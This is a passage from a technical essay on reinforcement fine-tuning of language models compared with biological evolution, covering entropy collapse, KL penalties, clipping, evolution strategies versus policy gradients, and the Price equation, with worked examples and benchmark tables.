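where $A$ is the advantage. (For the ordinary gradient, the advantage again has an extra factor of $\pi$.) Entropy falls if the responses that are already probable have the higher advantages, and rises if the rare ones do. Selection can therefore increase variety for a while. If a model has two possible answers and the correct one grows from 1% to 50%, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69, and it only falls after that. In the experiments, though, the covariance was positive throughout, and it was larger on prompts the model already solved often. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement mostly strengthens what the base model tends to write anyway.

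### Lost methods

A fall in entropy may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy can be high either because a model has many correct strategies or because it gives many different wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore looks only at valid correct responses, sorts them by method, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the methods' shares to get an effective number of methods. If three methods make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the correct responses, the effective number is 2.8. If training changes the shares to 95%, 4% and 1%, it falls to 1.25. If training makes correct responses more likely by raising every method's probability by the same factor, the effective number doesn't change.

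Bu and colleagues show theoretically how selection can eliminate a useful method. In their simplified setting, an easy method solves most problems of a given type and a rarer one solves the rest. For example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is larger than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is larger than 2.11 + 1.0 requires a calculation. They prove that REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually push the probability of the rare method below any threshold, even with exact gradients. The easy method is selected because it earns more reward on average, but the model ends up failing the problems that need the calculation. They warn that their setting may not carry over directly to large language models.

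Variety also declines on prompts outside training. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and entropy also fell on programming and instruction-following prompts, but by less. Barzdukas and colleagues created an extreme case with two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions under label A and refused them under label B, while Bob did the opposite. After GRPO on questions with label A, the model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on the same kind of question with label B fell from 40% to zero.

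### Several rounds of self-training

Chance also removes variants. When a model learns to reproduce a finite sample of its own output, a rare variant may be missing from the sample. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that if diversity is measured as the probability that two random draws differ, each round with $n$ samples removes on average a fraction $1/n$ of it. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that this process is mathematically the same as the standard model of genetic drift. When Gilestro repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures of handwritten digits, with no grader involved, its output shrank from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) argues that selection can speed up these losses.

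Filtering strengthens drift because it leaves fewer samples to learn from. If two of eight responses are correct and the model learns to reproduce only those two, the expected diversity among its correct responses halves. After five such rounds, only 3% of it remains. A policy-gradient step removes much less diversity. If each step moves the shares a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sample, it removes a fraction $\alpha^2/n$ of the diversity. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 2$ correct responses per step, 450 steps remove only about 2%. Drift should therefore matter more for methods that imitate each filtered batch thoroughly, such as RAFT and ReST, than for small on-policy steps. This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a real network might relearn a method from its successes on other prompts.

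The measured losses are smaller than thorough imitation would produce. When Zhu and colleagues trained their model only on successes, its MATH score with 256 attempts fell by less than six points.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the base model. For one prompt, training then maximises

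$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference model cancels:

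$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference model uses a common correct method 9.9% of the time and a rare correct method 0.1% of the time, and is wrong the remaining 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At the optimum, 99.0% of responses use the common method, 1.0% use the rare one, and 0.04% are wrong. The rare method is now ten times as common as before, and the ratio between the two methods is still 99 to 1. Without the penalty, the common method would crowd out the rare one under the ordinary softmax gradient.

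*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct response gains probability in proportion to its probability under the base model, and treats this as one cause of diversity collapse. But proportional gains leave the ratios between correct responses unchanged. If correct methods disappear despite the penalty, it is more likely that training stopped short of the optimum or that the rare methods were never sampled.

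When Cui and colleagues added the penalty, entropy stabilised but accuracy got worse. This may be why the ProRL experiment kept renewing its reference model.

The closest biological parallel to the KL penalty seems to be migration from a mainland whose population never changes. The penalty changes the effective reward of each behaviour to $r_i - \beta \log(p_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$, so a behaviour gets a bonus when it is rarer than in the reference model. It adds no new samples, whereas migrants arrive regardless of fitness and can bring back a type that has died out. Gilestro applies the migration comparison to adding real data in each round of self-training, and finds that the number of real samples matters rather than their share. As long as real samples are a minority, one per generation preserves two thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%.

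The two mechanisms also preserve inferior types to different degrees. Under migration or mutation, doubling a rare type's disadvantage roughly halves its share. Under the penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, raising the reward gap from 1 to 2 makes wrong responses about 22,000 times rarer relative to correct ones. The penalty probably has no real counterpart in nature, because it's hard to think of an organism whose fitness depends on how common its type was in one particular ancestral population. Rare types do sometimes have an advantage, as when predators overlook prey with unusual colours, but that advantage depends on how rare the type is at present.

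### Entropy bonuses and temperature

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, in which all options are equally likely. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ alone, so nonsense gets as much probability as a rare but sensible idea with the same reward. Suppose that, for a single choice, one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The optimal policy chooses the right token 99.98% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$, but only 18% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The bonus acts like mutation, which also produces mostly useless variants. In 1971 Manfred Eigen described a similar limit in biology, a mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the best sequence common.

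Cui and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity with Qwen2.5-7B. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 stabilised entropy, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus avoids guessing a fixed weight, which may explain its better result.

Sampling at a higher temperature $T$ changes the rollouts without changing the objective. It raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 1.5$, options with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% get about 79%, 17% and 4%, so the rarest appears four times as often. The harm from a higher temperature grows with the length of the response. If a solution requires 100 choices between a right and a wrong token, and the model gets each right 99% of the time at $T = 1$, it succeeds in 37% of attempts at $T = 1$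 and about 1% at $T = 1.5$. Mutation is again the parallel, since a higher mutation rate does more damage to a long genome than to a short one.

Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. Barzdukas and colleagues noticed that sampling at temperature zero, which always takes the most probable token, seemed to magnify small imbalances between Alice and Bob. At temperature zero, training raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.63. In preliminary runs at temperature one, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60, doubling just as Alice's share did.

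### Clipping

The clipping in PPO and GRPO restricts rare tokens most. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 while a batch is in use, whereas a very common token never reaches its upper limit. Clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one unchanged. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this prevented entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

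Cui and colleagues target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. These are few. In the first training step of a Qwen2.5-7B model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises the highest-covariance tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The results, in percent, were as follows, with averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

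| Training | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 30.8 |

Clip-higher raised entropy early on but later became unstable. When entropy under plain GRPO had plateaued, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. However, Cui and colleagues found no general relationship between the level of entropy they maintained and accuracy, so the gains may come partly from something other than entropy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) used a clipping limit that adapts during training, along with changes to the advantages, and report that their models stayed easier to train on new tasks. Similarly, a population with more genetic variation gives selection more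 variants to act on when the environment changes.

None of these clipping rules adds variants the way mutation or migration does. A limit on growth loosely resembles a maximum number of offspring, but there is no obvious biological parallel for exempting the variants whose success would reduce diversity most.

### Rewarding coverage and novelty

Some developers train directly for pass@k, which *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an explicit incentive for varied successes. That incentive comes from uncertainty across prompts. On a single prompt with independent attempts, pass@k depends only on the total probability of success, so one method that works 30% of the time scores the same as three that contribute 10% each.

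Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't predict which one a problem needs. With one attempt, the best policy is to always use A, which succeeds on 60% of problems. With two attempts, the best policy is to use A 60% of the time and B otherwise, which succeeds on 76% of problems, but on only 52% if given one attempt. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that germinate in different years, so that one drought can't kill them all.

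Another approach gives extra reward to final answers that are rare in the training history or the current batch. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that these bonuses reduce entropy collapse and improve accuracy. Unusually coloured prey have a similar advantage. If a problem has only one correct answer, though, the bonus helps mainly until the model finds it, because any new answer after that must be wrong.

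### New tasks and new material

Harder prompts bring back differences in reward. If a developer replaces prompts that a model solves 99% of the time with ones it solves half the time, the share of groups that produce a gradient rises from about 8% to 99%. Bu and colleagues prove in their simplified model that rejecting easy questions also helps preserve rare methods. In biological terms, switching to harder prompts is a change of environment, which can favour variants that were previously rare or useless but does not itself create new ones.

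The variety of prompts matters as well as their difficulty. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further with smaller training sets. Among sets of the same size, it usually fell further when the problems were more alike. But a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000, so good accuracy does not always require keeping entropy high.

A developer can also add a second criterion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes training that collapsed with a single accuracy score but not with several rewards, including ones for efficiency and for grounding answers in evidence. These other scores can still distinguish between responses that all get full marks for accuracy, provided the scores don't just rise and fall with accuracy.

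Among the remedies, imported solutions, such as the teacher-written ones in Cai and colleagues' experiment, are the clearest case of migration. They can introduce reasoning that the model has rarely or never produced, whereas the KL penalty can only preserve what the reference model already had.

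## The update step: a gradient in place of random mutation

A score is a single number that contains no information about the weights that produced the response. An organism's success likewise doesn't reveal which genetic changes would make its offspring more successful, so mutations arise whether or not they help, and natural selection acts on the results. The main difference is that reinforcement fine-tuning includes a calculation of how changing each weight would affect the probability of the scored response.

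### What backpropagation computes

The REINFORCE update multiplies the reward by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. This gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the response's log-probability would change if that weight increased. Backpropagation computes all the entries by applying the chain rule from the network's output back to its input. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, however many weights there are.

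A network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ to get a score $z$, and answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With an input of 1, $a = 2$ and $b = -0.5$, the score is −1 and the probability of "yes" is 27%. The derivatives of the log-probability of "yes" are −0.37 for $a$ and +1.46 for $b$. If the network answers "yes" and earns a reward of 1, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers $a$ to 1.96 and raises $b$ to −0.35, and the probability of "yes" rises to 33%. The grader supplied only the reward, and the derivatives determined the direction and relative size of each weight's change.

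The reward doesn't affect the derivatives. If "yes" had been wrong and earned −1, the update would have used the same derivatives with their signs reversed. The gradient therefore shows exactly how the weights produce a response, but not why the response succeeded. Every token still gets the same credit, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, however many weights the update changes. The gradient also doesn't show what reward other responses would have earned. If an untried method would have worked better, the update changes its probability only as a side effect.

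In an organism, a mutation both creates a new trait and stores it in a form that offspring can inherit. Reinforcement fine-tuning also depends on random trials, but it does these two jobs in separate steps. Random sampling produces the new behaviour, and a gradient update then writes it into the weights.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of training methods that mutate the weights themselves. In the original version from the 1960s, the computer compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better of the two. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a later version to whole language models. In each round, the computer makes $N$ temporary copies of the weights $\theta$ and adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to copy $i$, where $\epsilon_i$ contains an independent standard normal number for every weight. Each copy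 answers the training problems, always choosing its most probable token, and gets a total reward $R_i$. The parent then moves to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1 + \dots + Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

Here $Z_i$ is $R_i$ standardised across the $N$ copies, just as GRPO standardises rewards across a group of responses. Typical settings are $N = 30$, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$.

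ES resembles natural selection more than the policy gradient does, because the variation arises in the weights and without regard to its usefulness. It isn't literally natural selection, though, because the computer discards all the offspring and makes the next parent from a blend of their mutations rather than copying any one of them. An offspring with a below-average score moves the parent in the opposite direction to its mutation, whereas a failed mutant in nature has no such effect on later generations.

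### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

ES estimates the gradient of the reward from the scores of the offspring. We can work out how good the estimate is if the reward is a linear function of the weights over the range of the noise. Let $\hat g$ be a vector of length one along the true gradient, and split each mutation into $\epsilon_i = u_i\hat g + \epsilon_i^{\perp}$, where $\epsilon_i^{\perp}$ is at right angles to the gradient. Only $u_i$ affects the reward, so $Z_i \approx u_i$, and the update is proportional to

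$$\sum_{i=1}^N u_i\epsilon_i = S\,\hat g + \sum_{i=1}^N u_i\epsilon_i^{\perp}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^N u_i^2$$

For given values of $u_i$, the second part is random noise with variance $S$ in each of the other $d-1$ directions, where $d$ is the number of weights. Its squared length is therefore $SQ$, with $Q$ a sum of $d-1$ squared standard normal numbers. The squared cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is

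$$\cos^2 = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + SQ} = \frac{S}{S+Q}$$

The denominator is a sum of $N+d-1$ independent terms of the same kind, and $N$ of them are in the numerator. On average each term makes up an equal share of the total, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{N}{N+d-1}$$

With $N = 30$ and a billion weights, this share is 3 in 100 million, or an angle of about 89.99 degrees between the update and the gradient. It would take about a billion offspring for half the update's squared length to lie along the gradient. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives nearly the same share, $(N+2)/(N+d+1)$, by dividing the average squared length of the useful part of the update by that of the whole update.

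### Noise from weights and noise from tokens

Policy-gradient estimates are noisy too, but the noise comes from the choice of tokens. Suppose a response contains $T$ yes-or-no choices, each with even odds, and only one of them determines the reward. Assume also that each choice depends on its own direction in weight space and that all have equally large effects. In $M$ successful responses, the deciding choice is right every time, while the others vary at random. When training adds up the $M$ gradients, the deciding choice contributes a squared length proportional to $M^2$ and each of the others contributes about $M$. The share of the squared length along the true gradient is therefore about

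$$\frac{M^2}{M^2 + M(T-1)} = \frac{M}{M+T-1}$$

This is the formula for ES with the number of choices in place of the number of weights. For 30 successes and 1,000 choices, it gives 2.9%, about a million times the figure for ES in a network with a billion weights. For a single choice it gives 100%, so even one successful response points exactly along the gradient in a network of any size.

Longer responses make the policy gradient noisier. In ES, the noise enters once, before the first token, so the ES formula doesn't depend on response length. Qiu and colleagues consider this an advantage for tasks with long responses and one reward at the end. The effect can be smaller than the token count implies, though, because a model is nearly certain of most tokens. A thousand yes-or-no choices with 99% odds add only about as much noise as 40 even ones. Under these assumptions, the policy gradient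 should easily beat ES on any network with billions of weights.

### Results with thirty offspring

Earlier researchers had made the same judgement. According to Qiu and colleagues, previous implementations of ES used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights at most. Qiu and colleagues used 30 offspring and tested seven models on the Countdown arithmetic game. They gave every method the same number of problem evaluations and tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, while ES kept one set of settings throughout. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the better of two GRPO versions (8 or 30 responses per problem):

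| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on every model. The smallest Qwen model may show why ES can help where a policy gradient fails. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain a success, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. ES compares totals over many problems, so a few scattered successes are enough to rank the offspring.

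In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short answers. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES, used without a KL penalty, produced none in any of its four runs per setting. At the smaller noise scale, ES reached a reward of 0.889 at a divergence of 0.27 from the base model. The GRPO settings reached rewards of 0.867 to 0.911 at divergences of 0.86 to 1.59.

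ES's advantage on Countdown may be so large partly because the baselines were weak. In the earlier experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, PPO brought a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to about 60%, which equals the ES score in the table and is three times the PPO score. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of the model and set up the task differently, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can do much better on this game than the table shows.

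### Later tests

Hoy and colleagues tested ES independently on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 200 training problems per task. They found smaller differences between the methods:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

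ES with 300 rounds came first on all four tasks, but by the reported settings it generated 300 × 30 × 200 = 1.8 million responses per task, compared with 20 × 200 × 8 = 32,000 for GRPO. ES doesn't need backpropagation, which saves memory and some computation, but this comparison doesn't support the claim that it learns from fewer samples.

In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) criticise Qiu and colleagues for training on a single fixed batch of 200 problems. They instead used the standard GSM8K training set in small, shuffled batches. Averaged over their models, ES reached 75.97%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%. Sun and colleagues had a reason to stress the weakness of plain ES, because they were promoting their own modification of it, which reached 78.27%. But their result fits a later summary from Cognizant, the laboratory where most of the original team work. *Evolution Strategies at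 Scale* (2026) describes ES as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics, a weaker claim than the one for Countdown.

The quality of the scores also matters. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, adapted ES as a baseline for a setting with no correct answers to score against, where it left three of four models slightly below their starting averages. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that even two offspring can be enough on some tasks if the developer doesn't standardise the rewards. With two offspring, standardised rewards are always +1 and −1 unless there is a tie, so the weights move as far when one offspring solves one more problem than the other as when it solves fifty more. Standardisation may therefore explain some failures with small populations.

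The evidence indicates that ES with about 30 offspring can fine-tune models of up to 8 billion parameters to roughly the accuracy of GRPO on fairly short tasks. That is far better than one would expect from the angle of 89.99 degrees.

### Why the noise does so little harm

Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have a low effective dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that training could adapt a pretrained model well by adjusting a small number of coordinates instead of all its weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites more recent work with similar results, including a case where a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

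A low effective dimension doesn't make the ES estimate more accurate. The update still contains noise in all $d$ directions, but most of it changes nothing the grader measures. To see the effect on speed, suppose the reward curves downwards with strength $q$ in $r$ directions, including that of the gradient $g$, and is flat in all the others. The average ES step moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient, and its average squared length within the $r$ directions is $\alpha^2(N+r+1)/N$. The average improvement is therefore

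$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert - \frac{q\,\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{N+r+1}{N}$$

Choosing the best $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2q}\cdot\frac{N}{N+r+1}$$

The first factor is the most that a step along the exact gradient could achieve. With 30 offspring and $r$ = 1,000, an ES step achieves up to 2.9% of that, even if the network has a billion weights. If the reward curved equally in all billion directions, the figure would be 3 in 100 million. Real networks have neither equal curvature nor perfectly flat directions, but the calculation shows how a very poor estimate of the gradient's direction can still produce useful progress.

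Hoy and colleagues found direct evidence of noise in flat directions. If an update is almost pure noise, the weights should follow a random walk, and their squared distance from the start after $t$ rounds should be $\alpha^2 d\,t/N$. With $\alpha = 0.00075$, $d$ = four billion weights, $t = 100$ rounds and $N = 30$ offspring, the predicted distance is 86.6. The measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and reached about the same accuracy.

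In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 500 rounds on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with a fixed set of 800 problems for each. For much of the training, all 30 offspring scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. If every mutant in a natural population were less fit than its parent, selection would remove the mutants and leave the population unchanged.

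ES can improve in this situation because it uses the differences between the failures. In a space with billions of dimensions, all random mutations have almost the same length, so the curvature of the reward lowers their scores by about the same amount. Suppose that amount is 5 points, while a mutation one standard deviation along the gradient gains 1 point. The best of 30 offspring typically lies about two standard deviations along the gradient, so it scores 3 points below the parent. With $\alpha$ at half of $\sigma$, the combined update gains half a point from the gradient. It is also about 11 times shorter than a single mutation, because averaging cancels much of the noise, and the loss from curvature falls by a factor of 120 to 0.04 points. The parent's score therefore rises by about 0.46 points.

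Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a short distance towards the best offspring alone. The model still improved, but more slowly than with the full update. Smaller mutations produced offspring that beat the parent but made training worse, because tiny irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between good and bad directions. Whether offspring beat the parent is therefore a poor guide to how well ES works.

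*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the sideways movement is harmful because it makes training unstable, and searches only in a small set of directions that earlier gradient steps have shown to be useful. This method puts some gradient information back into the mutations.

### Claims that mutation and selection equal gradient descent

A simple model of natural selection follows the gradient on average. Suppose a parent produces one mutant by adding a small random change $\delta$ that is equally likely to point in any direction, and either the mutant or an unchanged copy survives. The chance that the mutant survives rises smoothly with its fitness advantage, which for small mutations is $g\cdot\delta$. The chance is then about $\tfrac12 + k\,g\cdot\delta$ for some constant $k$, and the average change is

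$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(\tfrac12 + k\,g\cdot\delta)\big] = k\sigma^2 g$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutation in each direction. Opposite mutations are equally common, but the one that points uphill survives more often, so the average step lies along the gradient.

The argument requires a fixed fitness function, a genome made of a fixed number of continuous quantities, and mutations that have no preferred direction and are small enough that curvature can be ignored. It also assumes a population of one or two without sexual reproduction. A large population also works if its genes mix freely, so that each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. But real DNA is discrete, and an organism's fitness often depends on what others are doing.

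Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a related result for neural networks in 2021. Their algorithm generates a random mutation of the weights and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the change in error. When the mutations are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent. In simulations, they found a close match for mutations of finite size too. In 2023, Andrei Kucharavy and colleagues showed that some evolutionary algorithms based on the Gillespie–Orr model of adaptation, in which useful mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, are equivalent under certain conditions to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on random batches of data. They used the equivalence to apply ideas from each field to the other, for example about why training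 finds flat regions of the error.

One objection is that selection does not always scale its steps with the slope. In ordinary gradient descent, a slope ten times as steep produces a step ten times as long. The simple model above does the same only because its survival probability changes smoothly. If the fitter of the two always survives, the average step is about $0.4\sigma$ along the gradient, however steep the slope. A defender can reply that popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps, and that the claim concerns the broad family of noisy gradient methods. This answers the objection but weakens the claim, because those methods behave differently, which is why developers choose between them.

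The noise also differs. If some training examples push two weights up together and others push them down together, with an average push of zero, SGD moves the two weights together at random, whereas symmetric mutations move them independently. With a randomly changing environment in the model of evolution, selection would also favour the two changes together. This would add correlated noise, but the independent noise from mutations would remain, and it would dominate in a large network with mostly flat directions.

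Agreement on direction is also unsurprising if a method tests only nearby points and treats all directions alike, because only the gradient then distinguishes one direction from another. For almost any rule that prefers higher scores, the average step therefore has to point along the gradient or directly against it.

Fine-tuning with ES doesn't satisfy the small-mutation assumption. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the ES update approaches the true derivative in large networks if the noise per weight shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. This means the total length of a mutation, $\sigma\sqrt d$, must shrink toward zero, but it is about 84 for a model with 7 billion weights and $\sigma$ = 0.001. Dailey and colleagues' offspring were all worse than their parents because curvature affected their scores more than the gradient did. Each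 offspring also always chooses its most probable token, so its reward changes only when a token changes. As the weights vary, the reward therefore moves in steps with no useful slope, and ES follows the slope of the average reward over many nearby weight settings.

### Speed and the choice of solution

Two methods with the same average direction can differ greatly in speed. With strict selection and a billion weights, an accepted mutation has a length of about $31{,}600\sigma$, while the average progress per trial is $0.4\sigma$. A gradient step can make the same progress without the sideways movement that accounts for nearly all of the mutation's length. How much that movement slows training depends on the curvature, which comparing average directions leaves out. Whitelam and colleagues' theorem has the same limit because it describes the average over many runs, whereas a developer usually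 trains a model once and a lineage evolves once.

Methods that share an average direction can still find different solutions. ES maximises the average reward over nearby weight settings, which for a smooth reward is roughly the reward at the centre minus a penalty for curvature. It should therefore favour a broad region with a reward of 0.8 over a narrow peak with a reward of 1 if most of the offspring miss the peak. Biologists call a similar effect survival of the flattest, in which a type whose mutants remain viable can displace a fitter type whose mutants die when mutation rates are high. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this preference protects ES against tricks such as the meaningless symbols, because a trick may stop working when the weights change slightly. Sun and colleagues instead attribute ES's weaker GSM8K results to a tendency to move towards sharp peaks. In theory, the averaged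 reward supports Qiu and colleagues, but neither argument establishes what happens in a real model with only 30 offspring.

Hoy and colleagues compared the final weights. The changes from ES and GRPO were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. ES changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 88% of them almost untouched. Yet models with weights on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves, so both methods had reached the same broad region of good weights for the trained tasks. After training on all four tasks in sequence, however, the ES model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%.

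## Splitting a training step into selection and transmission

In each training step, a grader favours some responses over others, and then an update changes the weights. The Price equation can account for these two effects separately because it splits the change in an average trait into selection and transmission. According to *Price's equation made clear*, George Price first applied the equation to genetics and later extended it to other kinds of change.

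### Deriving the equation

Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the old population and has a trait value $z_i$, such as height. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the new population that descends from type $i$, and let $z_i'$ be the average trait of those descendants. The change in the overall average is

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

If we subtract and add $\sum_i q_i' z_i$, this becomes

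$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The relative fitness of type $i$ is $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, which averages one over the old population. The first sum is then $\mathbb{E}(wz) - \bar z$, which is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, and the second is the average of $w\,\Delta z$:

$$\Delta\bar z = \text{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if individuals with high values of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their parents. Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that this average weights each parent by its fitness, so a parent with few descendants contributes little.

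### One fine-tuning step

Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and only the last two are correct. The average length is 250. A filter keeps the two correct responses, so the relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the selection term is

$$\frac{0\cdot100 + 0\cdot200 + 2\cdot300 + 2\cdot400}{4} - 250 = 100$$

If training reproduced the two correct responses perfectly, the average would rise to 350 tokens. Suppose the updated model averages only 290. The total change is then +40, so the transmission term is −60, which means the new responses average 60 tokens shorter than the correct responses they descend from.

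Nothing in the training process determines which new response descends from which old one, though. Suppose the new responses have lengths of 200, 260, 320 and 380 tokens. If the two shorter ones descend from the 300-token response and the two longer ones from the 400-token response, the average changes in length are −70 and −50. If the parents are swapped, the changes are −170 and +50. Both assignments average −60, so the total doesn't depend on which one we choose.

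The transmission term contains everything the gradient step does beyond reweighting the samples. In this example, it may only mean that the step was small. If the model can write only these four responses, and the update raises the probability of each correct one from 25% to 35% and lowers that of each wrong one to 15%, the average length is 290 tokens. The model has then moved 40% of the way from its old distribution to the filtered one. But the same −60 could also arise because the model learned a shorter method from other problems, or because a KL penalty pulled it back towards a reference model that writes shorter responses. It could also be sampling noise, since the average of four responses this varied has a standard error of about 65 tokens. A real measurement would need many more responses.

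### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler equation to predict how a population will respond to selection:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population, and $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation. The ratio $R/S$ is the realized heritability. In the example, $S$ is 100 tokens and $R$ is 40, so the realized heritability is 0.4.

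*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the breeder's equation among the results that follow from Price's. To derive it, we have to assume that offspring keep on average a fixed fraction $h^2$ of their parent's difference from the population average. Then $\Delta z_i = -(1-h^2)(z_i - \bar z)$, and the transmission term is

$$\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z) = -(1-h^2)\,\text{Cov}(w,z)$$

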